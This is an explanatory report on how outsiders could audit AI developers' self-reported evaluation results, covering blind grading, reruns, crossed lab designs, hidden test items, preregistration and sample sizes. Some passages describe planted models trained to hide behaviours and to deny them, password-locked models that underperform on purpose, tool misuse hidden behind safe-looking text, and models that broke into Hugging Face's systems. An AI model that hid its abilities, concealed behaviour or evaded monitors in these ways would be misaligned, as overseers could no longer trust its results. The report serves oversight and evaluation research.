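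A developer could undermine blind rescoring by handing over incomplete transcripts. Masters and colleagues reanalysed a public set of 4,855 answers whose text looked safe and found that in 1,002 (21%) the model had taken a forbidden action with a tool. A grader who saw only the text would have passed all 1,002. Human graders may also recognise a model from its style, so the auditor should ask them to guess the developer and check whether they do better than chance.

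The main burden is the graders' time. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. Developers who follow it state whether human grading was blind and how well the graders agreed. In one of the sample reports, three graders each spend an average of eight minutes per question. At that rate, grading 1,000 answers would take them 400 hours in total.

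### Rerunning the developer's protocol

If a faithful rerun gives a worse result, the developer may have picked its best runs, dropped awkward ones or done something that isn't in the protocol. The protocol therefore has to be complete. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a tester should preserve: the exact model version, the software and hardware, the text-generation settings, every request, the scoring rules, and digital fingerprints of the raw files.

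Even a complete record doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of these additions can depend on how busy the server is, and tiny differences can change which word the model produces next.

The auditor must therefore decide in advance how large a difference to accept. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) argues that this tolerance limits what reruns can verify, however many there are. If the auditor accepts any harm rate within 0.5 points of the published one, a developer can understate every rate by 0.4 points and still pass every check. The auditor could still notice that the differences nearly always favoured the developer.

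Rerunning everything is expensive, but a random sample can deter a developer from exaggerating. The developer first commits to its full set of results, and the auditor then chooses which to rerun. If a share q of the results is wrong and each rerun of a wrong result exposes it, the chance of catching at least one in n reruns is about

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 10% of results are wrong, rerunning 20 of them would catch at least one error about 88% of the time. The real chance is lower, because small exaggerations are hard to distinguish from noise.

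A developer could also supply a safer version of the model for the rerun. Secure hardware could prevent this by computing a fingerprint of the model during the test and checking that the public version has the same one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated this was one to four years away. It also said developers' self-reported results alone provide very little confidence.

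### An outsider's own protocol

Rerunning a developer's test reproduces its weaknesses along with its results. If the developer chose mild requests, the auditor will use them too and get the same low rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors be free to choose their own metrics and criteria.

Equal access means that the developer and the outsider test the same version of the model with the same safeguards on or off, and have the same freedom to retrain it or read its reasoning. Without equal access, the outsider might report a lower harm rate only because they couldn't test the model properly.

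In the example, the outsider's rate is higher, so weak elicitation by the outsider can't explain the gap. The developer may have been less skilled, or the outsider's requests may have been harsher than anything real users would send. The two teams can narrow this down by exchanging protocols. If the developer's staff run the outsider's test and get 5.8%, nearly all of the twofold difference comes from the test. If they get 3.5%, much of it comes from how the two teams run the test.

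A developer could choose a softer test honestly, and the best evidence of whether it did is a record of the alternatives. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried and on which models. The paper notes that trying fifteen versions is not misconduct. But if a developer tried fifteen and published the one with the lowest harm rate, its stake in the result would be a plausible reason for the choice.

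This step is the most demanding, since it requires weeks of expert work, a large computing budget, access to confidential systems and the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Unreported tests and registration

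The first three steps examine a test that the developer chose to publish. Suppose the developer ran ten tests of harmful behaviour and published six, which averaged 2.0%, while the other four averaged 5.0%. The average of all ten is 3.2%, so selective reporting understated the rate of harmful behaviour by a factor of 1.6. This factor is separate from the threefold gap because it comes from the choice of which tests to publish, not from the result of any one test.

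An auditor needs internal records to find tests that the developer left out. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". The auditor also needs to know why the developer left them out. A fault in a test is a good reason to exclude its result, but that explanation is more convincing if the developer found the fault before seeing the score.

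This comparison is much easier if the developer registers its plan before testing by depositing a dated copy with a third party. The plan lists the tests, the scoring rules, the reasons for excluding results and the thresholds at which the developer would call a model dangerous. An auditor can then see which tests the developer dropped and which thresholds it changed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks whether such a plan was public, whether it came before the evaluation was developed, and whether it set out how to choose and exclude tasks.

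A developer can cheat by testing the model privately and then registering a plan that suits the results, or by registering a plan so vague that any result fits it.

One solution is to register the evaluation plan before the model exists, as in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026). The researchers tried their method on 14 existing models, and on 25 March 2026 they registered their data, 11 test configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds. They then applied the plan to six models released later. A developer could register the safety tests for its next model before training starts.

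Registration costs little money, but *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that it can cause stress and make projects longer. Researchers who have used it recommend it anyway. AI journals and conferences don't require it, so a developer currently has little to lose by not registering.

### The crossed design

Two developers can also test their own and each other's models. Call them labs A and B, and write each score with the evaluator first and the model second, so that AB is lab A's score for lab B's model. Each score depends on how high the lab tends to score every model (e), how good the model is (m) and any extra that a lab's own model gets from that lab (o):

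AA = e_A + m_A + o_A

AB = e_A + m_B

BA = e_B + m_A

BB = e_B + m_B + o_B

If we add the two own-model scores and subtract the other two, every e and m appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only o_A + o_B remains. Half of that is the average own-model advantage:

own-model advantage = (AA + BB − AB − BA) / 2

Here is an invented example with scores on a coding benchmark.

| | Model A | Model B |
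|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 74% | 66% |
| Lab B tests | 68% | 70% |

Model A scores 6 points higher when its own lab tests it than when the other lab does (74 − 68), and model B scores 4 points higher (70 − 66). The own-model advantage is the average of these gaps, 5 points. If lab A is a point better at getting high scores from any model, this adds a point to model A's gap and subtracts a point from model B's, so the average stays the same.

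Percentages close to 0% or 100% don't add up in this simple way, so log odds are safer. Here they give an advantage of 0.24, an odds ratio of about 1.27. When a low score favours the developer, a negative result means the labs favoured their own models.

Differences in model quality cancel out, and so do general differences in the labs' skill, leniency or computing budget. The effect of training on the test also cancels out, because it inflates a model's score whoever tests it, so this design can't detect it.

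Effects specific to a lab testing its own model do not cancel. Engineers at lab A know which instructions suit their model and how it uses tools, so they may get a higher score from it without any bias. This familiarity is part of o_A, and the formula can't separate it from allegiance. The formula also can't distinguish favouring one's own model from treating a rival's model badly, since either would raise the result.

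The labs could reduce the effect of familiarity by exchanging prompts and training each other's staff. But if a gap closes under shared rules, either familiarity or bias could have caused it, because the rules also limit biased choices. Delivery checks in psychotherapy trials have the same problem.

Comparing coding and hacking tests is more informative because familiarity should raise a lab's scores for its own model on both, while a stake in the results should raise the coding score and, if the lab wants its model to look safe, lower the hacking score. If f is the effect of familiarity and s is the effect of the stake, the own-model advantage is f + s on coding and f − s on hacking. For example, if these advantages are +0.24 and −0.10 in log odds, then f = (0.24 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.07 and s = (0.24 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.17. This calculation assumes that familiarity helps equally on both tests and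 that the stake has an equally strong effect on each, so the two tests should require similar skills.

Two labs can provide only an average. Lab A might favour its model by 10 points and lab B by none. A neutral third lab, C, would allow a separate estimate for each:

o_A = (AA − AB) − (CA − CB)

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same idea to AI judges, with human raters in place of the neutral lab. Nine models answered 596 prompts and rated their own and one another's answers. A regression estimated how lenient each judge was, how closely it followed the human ratings, and how much extra it gave its own answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

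Their method has a weakness similar to that of the crossed design. It assumes that, apart from any self-preference, judges and humans have the same preferences. If a judge rates a certain style higher than people do and also writes in that style, the regression will count this as self-preference.

No published study has yet filled the whole grid for two developers in this way. In the exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, each company ran only its own tests. Government institutes have run shared tests, including one on the safety of AI agents by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the participants came from eight countries and the European Commission. An earlier pilot ran one model on two software platforms and compared the effects of different methods, according to an account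 published by NIST, the US standards agency. These exercises can show how much evaluators differ in general, but they can't measure an own-model advantage because the institutes have no models of their own to favour.

The design also requires rivals to give each other access to models with fewer safeguards than usual. Labs that expect to test each other again might agree, even tacitly, to rate each other's models generously, which would raise AB and BA and hide some of the own-model advantage.

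### Hidden test items

Hidden questions can reveal that a model has trained on the test, which reruns and crossed designs can't do. The fairest method is to write all the questions together, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. Because the split is random, the two halves should be equally hard. If a later model scores 80% on the public half and 68% on the hidden half, and there are enough questions, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. The result shows that exposure to the questions inflated the score, but not whether the developer intended it.

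Hidden questions lose their value with use. In their analysis of randomised tests, Truong and colleagues assume that a developer sees k tasks in every round and gradually works out what the evaluator tends to ask. After t rounds with N possible tasks, their upper limit on the harm from tailoring the model to the test is proportional to

kt / (kt + N)

Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the score noisier. Suppose a model's scores across a pool of 1,000 tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points. With 50 tasks per round, the overall score has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and the limit reaches 20% of its maximum after five rounds. With 200 tasks, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, but the limit reaches 50%. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep adding new kinds of task, which makes hidden tests expensive to maintain.

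The questions can also leak during the test if the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can record every question. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the model and the test together inside protected hardware, so that the developer can't see the questions and the auditor can't copy the model. The hardware then issues a cryptographic proof of the result, which anyone can check in a public register.

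### Protocols agreed by opposed parties

If a developer helps design the test and agrees beforehand what each result would mean, it can't easily dismiss an unwelcome result by saying that the outsider ran the wrong test.

Psychologists tried this with one of their field's most disputed findings. In 2011 Daryl Bem reported that people could guess which of two curtains on a screen would hide an erotic picture, although a computer chose the curtain only after they had guessed. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, describe a replication that 15 supporters and 14 opponents of Bem's interpretation helped design. A later study that reused the procedures, *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, reports that Bem was involved in developing them.

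The panel agreed on the sample sizes, the four statistical tests and the conclusion that would follow from each outcome. Ten laboratories then collected the data, which went straight to a public repository so that nobody could delete any of it without being noticed. Outside auditors checked the software and watched recordings of experimenters practising the procedure. People guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials, compared with 53.07% in Bem's experiment and the 50% expected by chance.

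Kekecs and colleagues also surveyed the experimenters and laboratory heads about their belief in the paranormal. An AI audit could similarly record each tester's stake and check whether it correlated with the results. But a joint protocol changes many choices at once, so auditors can't use it to identify which one distorted an earlier result.

The two sides can also agree on a test that avoids the real dispute. Consciousness researchers have run several such collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and record their predictions before collecting data. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that requiring a prediction from every theory can lead to a test that matters little to any of them. An AI developer and its critics might similarly settle on a test that threatens neither side's position.

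These projects are slow. Kekecs and colleagues began recruiting laboratories in June 2018 and finished collecting data in April 2022, and only 10 of the 37 laboratories that signed up took part. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes collaborations in its field that take years and cost millions of dollars, after which the losing side may just revise its theory. An AI model would be obsolete before such a project ended, so developers and critics would need to agree on a protocol once and apply it to each new model.

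### Planted models

An auditor can measure a testing team's skill directly with planted models, which researchers have trained to misbehave in a known way. The auditor could give the developer's team and an outside team the same unlabelled set of planted and ordinary models. If both teams find the planted behaviour equally often, but the developer's team finds half as much harm in its own model as the outside team does, a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

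Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess to it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and adding the most effective tool raised this to 58.0%.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations. A team's score on planted models may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would find a problem that arose naturally.

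The model also has to show the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only 7 passed. If a model barely shows its planted behaviour, a team that misses it hasn't necessarily done a bad job.

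AuditBench is free to use, but making and checking new planted models takes expertise and computing. A team could also undermine the test by identifying the planted models and searching them harder than its own. Mixing in ordinary models makes the planted ones harder to identify.

### When a low score favours the developer

A developer can get a reassuring result on a test of dangerous capabilities by making little effort to elicit them. Blind grading and reruns of the same test won't reveal this, because the model's answers will still be wrong. The audit therefore has to examine how much effort the developer put into elicitation.

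The effort a likely attacker could make is a better standard for these tests than the usual rule of equal budgets. If the developer and the auditor each spend a day on a hacking test, both may miss what a criminal group could achieve in a month. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety policies on this point and gave 75% to one that listed suitable techniques, such as retraining the model and connecting it to tools, but didn't specify how much computing power the company would use.

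The auditor can also ask the developer for scores at several levels of effort. Suppose a model solves 12% of hacking tasks after 10 hours of work on its prompts and tools, 20% after 20 hours and 28% after 40. The score is still rising, so 28% is a lower limit on what the model can do. If the developer stopped there, but kept working on its coding benchmarks until the scores levelled off, the difference in effort would be evidence that its stake in the results affected its testing.

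Planted models can also test how well a developer elicits a model's abilities. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Retraining such a model on a few good examples often recovered its hidden ability. An auditor could slip one of these models into the developer's testing process and withhold the password. If the developer reports that the model is harmless, its methods are too weak to support the same conclusion about its own model. Finding the hidden ability is weaker evidence that the methods are adequate, because real abilities may be harder to bring out than ones researchers have deliberately hidden.

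A low score may mean only that the model's safeguards made it refuse to answer. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which safeguards were active, how hard they tried to get around them and how often the model refused. An auditor should test the model both with and without safeguards and use the higher score, because the version without them doesn't always score higher. On two chemical and biological tests, an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the retraining that removed its refusals had also made it less capable.

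## How many models and test items would an audit need?

An audit of one model on one test may need from a few hundred to tens of thousands of items, depending on how small a gap it has to detect. A claim about developers in general also needs dozens of models, and adding test items can't make up for having too few models.

### Statistical power

Most studies of the Mozart effect had low statistical power, meaning they had little chance of detecting a real difference. An audit with the same weakness could easily clear a developer whose results are biased. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) write in *Statistical primer* that researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for 80% or 90% power. Researchers also have to choose the smallest difference that matters, which is not a statistical question.

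Suppose a developer and an outsider each test the same model on their own set of items, and the true rates are p₁ and p₂. The number of items each side needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A measured difference usually counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Chance will often make the measured difference smaller than the true one, so the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for 80% of studies to find a significant result. The smallest difference a study can reliably detect is therefore 2.8 standard errors.

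Telling a 1% rate of harmful responses from a 3% rate takes about 765 items per side (7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.02²). Telling 85% accuracy from 86% takes roughly 19,400 per side (7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1204) / 0.01²). The second comparison needs about 25 times as many items because the difference is half as large and scores near 85% vary much more than scores near 2%. The odds differ by a factor of about 3.1 in the first comparison and 1.08 in the second.

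Many safety tests are too small to detect differences like these. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 items, had 15% to 59% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Reaching 80% power would take 4,670 prompts per side. In Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a set of 35 harmful requests could detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 percentage points.

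Fewer items are enough to guess which of two models is better. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) found that 500 randomly chosen questions are usually enough to rank two models correctly when their scores differ by 2 points. An audit must meet a higher standard by showing that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

### Using the same items on both sides

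If both sides use the same items, only the items on which their results disagree contribute to the gap. Let d be the share of such items. Each item then adds +1, 0 or −1 to the difference, and the number of shared items needed is

n = 7.84 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a score of 85% from one of 86% takes about 3,900 questions if both sides use the same questions and disagree on 5% of them, or about 19,400 per side if they use different questions.

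The saving depends on d, which auditors rarely know in advance. The value of d can't be smaller than the gap itself, which is 1% here. If the two sets of results were unrelated, d would be about 25% and pairing would save nothing. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured d in a related setting by comparing AI models with compressed copies. The median across 1,707 comparisons was 12%. With that value, our example would need about 9,400 questions. Disagreement was lower on GPQA (4.8%) than on the easier MMLU (14%), so a test's difficulty is a poor guide to how many questions an audit needs.

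Pairing helps less when the behaviour is rare. If the harm rates are 1% and 3%, the two sets of results must differ on at least 2% of prompts, so the audit needs at least 384 shared prompts, about half of the 765. The auditor also needs the developer's result for every item, because the two overall rates don't show which items the results differ on.

### More runs or more questions?

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates run-to-run noise from the noise that comes from having a limited set of questions. If each side runs every question K times, the variance of the measured gap is

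(q + 2r / K) / n

Here r is the average variance between runs on one question, and q is the variance of the true gap from question to question. Running each question ten times instead of once cuts the contribution of r to a tenth but leaves q unchanged. Only adding more questions reduces the uncertainty from q.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. The table uses the same assumptions about difficulty, with r = 1/6, and corrects a small arithmetic error in the paper. The correlation describes how closely the two sides agree on which questions are hard for the model.

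| Runs per question | Smallest detectable gap, correlation 0.5 | Smallest detectable gap, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 points | 11.8 points |
| 10 | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |

Miller's example compares two different models, for which 0.5 is plausible. Two labs testing the same model should agree more closely, so the last column is more realistic for an audit.

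The value of q matters when an auditor wants to conclude that the developer overstates its model's scientific ability, because another 198 questions might show a different gap. An auditor who only wants to know whether the developer's score on these 198 questions is reproducible can ignore it. Wang found that run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so a few repeated runs are normally worthwhile.

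Repeated runs also let auditors check their margins of error. Kaplan had each model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, which should differ only by chance. On one set of questions, 2 of 40 comparisons showed a significant difference, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate. If an auditor found ten significant differences, the margins of error would be too narrow.

### Similar items and imperfect graders

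The figure of 765 assumes independent items, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. The usual correction multiplies the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and the audit needs about 1,450 prompts per side. The effect was much larger on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions.

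Several answers to the same prompt are also correlated. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers to each. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with harmful output runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so it includes both rates in our example. The card doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so we can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

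Graders' mistakes also increase the number of items an audit needs. Suppose an AI grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. True harmful-answer rates of 1% and 3% will be measured as 2.9% and 4.6%, and the audit will need about 1,830 items per side. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that allows for both kinds of error when checking whether a model's failure rate is below a limit.

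It is less clear whether auditors should spend money on more questions or better grading. Kaplan found that the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability and concluded that more questions would help more. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add error that more questions don't remove. These findings are compatible, because Kaplan measured how consistently one grader scored the same answers, while Messing considered what happens when the grader changes. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how the wording of instructions affects AI graders, shows the risk of relying on a few related graders. An earlier version used three graders from one company and found that wording had no effect on judgments of factual accuracy, but results from 24 graders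 did not support that conclusion.

### How many models?

For a claim about developers in general, suppose the true gap varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the audit measures each gap with a standard error of 1.5 points. To detect an average gap of 1 point, it needs

7.84 × (2² + 1.5²) / 1² = 49 models

Even if the audit measured every gap perfectly, it would need 32 models to detect an average gap of 1 point. With seven models, the number in Epoch AI's comparison, it could detect only an average gap of about 2.6 points. The number of models needed also rises steeply with the variation between gaps. The gaps in Donahue's collection of 194 pairs had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and with that much variation, detecting a 1-point average would take almost 950 models. Making the test settings more alike would probably be easier than finding that many models.

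In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), 1,200 answers in each condition were enough to clearly detect an average effect of 12.8 points. But six models were too few to estimate a correlation across models precisely, and the 95% interval ran from −0.85 to 0.70. The researchers recommend testing at least 15 to 20 models.

Models from one developer aren't independent, because the same company tests them with much the same staff, software and rules about what to publish. If a company always reports its best run, all its models will tend to show a positive gap, but those gaps are evidence of only one policy. Suppose the 49 models come from seven developers, seven from each, and gaps from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average gap is then multiplied by 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4, so the 49 models provide about as much information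 as 12 independent ones, and the smallest detectable average gap doubles to 2 points.

Testing more models from the same seven developers would barely help, since even an unlimited number could not bring the smallest detectable gap below 1.9 points. With that correlation, detecting a 1-point gap takes at least 25 developers. There may not be that many, since the survey of benchmarks in 2025 announcements covered 139 models but only 11 developers. An auditor could limit the claim to the developers tested, which needs less data because they are no longer treated as a sample of a larger group, but the result would be a poor guide to how another company behaves.

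### Pooling audits in one regression

A meta-regression can combine audits that used different budgets, access and software. Each result y is a score in log odds from one evaluator, for one model on one test:

y = a + b₁D + b₂(D × F) + b₃ log₂(B) + b₄A + b₅H + uD + e

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | A separate baseline for each combination of model and test |
| D | 1 if the model's developer ran the test, 0 if an outsider did |
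| F | +1 if a high score favours the developer, −1 if a low score does |
| B | Elicitation budget, as a multiple of a standard amount |
| A | 1 if the evaluator had full access to the model, 0 if not |
| H | 1 for the evaluator's own harness, 0 for a shared standard one |
| u | How far each developer's gap differs from the average developer's |
| e | Remaining error |

The baseline removes differences in model quality and test difficulty. It also absorbs F, so F appears only in combination with D. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ correspond to the effects of familiarity and stake in the crossed design.

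Suppose a developer reports 74% on a coding test and an outsider finds 61%, a gap of 0.60 in log odds. The developer spent eight times as much (three doublings), had full access and used its own harness. If b₃ is 0.10, b₄ is 0.05 and b₅ is 0.10, these differences account for 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.45 of the gap. The remaining 0.15 is b₁ + b₂. On a weapons test the remainder would be b₁ − b₂, so the pooled audits must include both kinds of test to separate the two coefficients.

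The auditor should also fit the regression without the budget term. A developer might spend little on weapons tests because it wants a low score, and adjusting for budget would then hide part of the bias. Adjusting for researchers' choices raised the same problem in the dispute over the immigration data.

The standard errors need to be clustered by developer, because errors shared across one developer's results don't cancel out as independent errors would. Miller's method adds up the errors within each cluster before squaring them. With only about ten developers, this method tends to understate the uncertainty, so the auditor should use a version designed for few clusters.

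An audit may have less usable data than the number of published scores suggests. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks, but these covered only 10.3% of the possible pairs of model version and benchmark. An outsider's score helps to measure a gap only if the developer has also published a score for the same pair.

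The regression can't separate developer status from access if the two always coincide. If every developer had full access and no outsider did, D and A would be identical, and we could estimate only the sum b₁ + b₄. A sum of 0.20 could be due entirely to developer status or entirely to access, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which. Statistical software often drops one of the two terms in this situation, and a careless reader might then mistake the whole 0.20 for a developer effect.

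The effects of D and A are also hard to separate when the two nearly coincide. If their correlation is 0.95, the variance of each estimate is about ten times what it would be if D and A were uncorrelated. Giving some outsiders full access, or having developers repeat some tests through the public version, would solve this. Access can also distort b₂. Switching off safeguards usually raises scores on weapons tests in particular, so if only developers can do it, the increase may hide a tendency to report low scores on those tests.

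### Testing many benchmarks at once

If an auditor tests 20 independent benchmarks at the 5% threshold and there are no real gaps, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, this raises the number of items needed to tell 1% from 3% from 765 to about 1,450 per side. Holm's method gives the same protection and loses slightly less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on.

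The required sample size grows with the number of comparisons. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), correcting for comparisons between every pair of 37 models raised the smallest detectable effect from d = 0.28 to d = 0.48 with a sample of 100. Detecting an effect of d = 0.28 after the correction would take a sample about three times as large.

Auditors can avoid most of this burden by choosing one pooled comparison in advance as the main result and treating individual benchmarks as exploratory. They should also group related benchmarks. As Lin and Lin point out, listing a benchmark twice gives the same measurements extra weight, and a dozen similar coding tests could likewise dominate an average. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles pairing, clustering and corrections for multiple tests.

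### Rare, severe behaviour

If a model gives no harmful answers in n independent tests, the upper 95% confidence limit on its harm rate is about 3/n. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts gives a limit of 0.57%, and that lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 prompts. Comparing two evaluators takes even more, about 78,000 prompts each to distinguish a harm rate of 0.01% from one of 0.03%. That is roughly a hundred times as many as it takes to distinguish 1% from 3%. Clean results from both a developer and an outsider are therefore weak evidence that the two would agree.

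Such low rates can still matter, because a rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 harmful conversations in 10 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites a forecast by Anthropic researchers that behaviours too rare to stand out in testing may have serious consequences at the scale of real use. Low rates also make grading harder. At 0.01%, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case.

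A more searching test can provide more information per attempt. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that would find harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result would multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if unsafe models produced harm on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But the campaign counts as a single trial even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. The auditor would also have to measure the campaign's detection rates on models known to be acceptable or unsafe.

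An auditor can also break a rare event into stages. If a model gets into a dangerous situation in 1% of runs and acts harmfully in 1% of those situations, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, but the auditor can measure each stage with a few thousand runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this idea to work from 1951. UK AISI measured something like the second stage in its test that started models partway through a sabotage attempt. The method gives the right overall rate only if the situations the auditor sets up resemble those the model would reach by itself.

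### Ruling out a large gap

A non-significant result can't show that a gap is small. To test for that, the auditor first chooses a margin, such as 2 points either way, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within it. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap above +2 points and one against a gap below −2 points.

If there is really no gap and the two sides disagree on a share d of the items, an 80% chance of success takes

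n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / margin²

With 5% disagreement, an audit would need about 1,070 shared questions for a margin of 2 points and about 4,280 for a margin of 1 point. Singh's published tables use a smaller multiplier, which gives only a 60% chance of passing both tests. In the example with 49 models, ruling out an average gap above 1 point would take 54 independent models.

The auditor has to set the margin before seeing the data, or they could choose one that the result satisfies. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. The size of the margin also affects what "equivalent" means. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points. Four models showed statistically significant gaps between the languages, but all the gaps were under 5 points, so the results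 counted as equivalent. That margin may be reasonable for comparing translations, but it would hide most of the gaps between developers and outsiders.

If the auditor didn't set a margin, Kaplan recommends reporting the smallest one that contains the 90% interval. For Epoch AI's seven models, the interval for the average gap runs from −0.5 to 2.7 points, so those data rule out an average gap above 2.7 points but not a gap of 2 points.

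An auditor could report a result like this: "On 1,100 shared questions, the developer's score was 0.4 points higher than ours (90% interval −0.7 to 1.5). This rules out a gap above 2 points on this test, but not a gap of 1 point." A report of the average gap across many models should also give how much the gap varies between them, because an average near zero could result from one developer overstating its scores by 5 points and another understating its scores by 5 points.

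## Who could run such an audit, and what biases would the auditors bring?

A few outside organisations now have enough access to run parts of such an audit, but none could run all of it. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there at the companies' invitation. They also have their own stakes, some of which favour reassuring findings and some alarming ones.

### Access inside Anthropic and OpenAI

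Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested models remotely, shortly before release. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4 and let them apply their own methods, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. An outsider can get an independent score this way, but can't see which tests the company ran but left out of its system card.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work in the company's offices and can use its internal systems, talk to its staff and read its documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days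 at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't query the model involved. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised outsiders the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

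OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Between them, the four will assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already said it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

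Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail about two of the agreements.

| Arrangement | Scope | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad risk assessments | Ongoing | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
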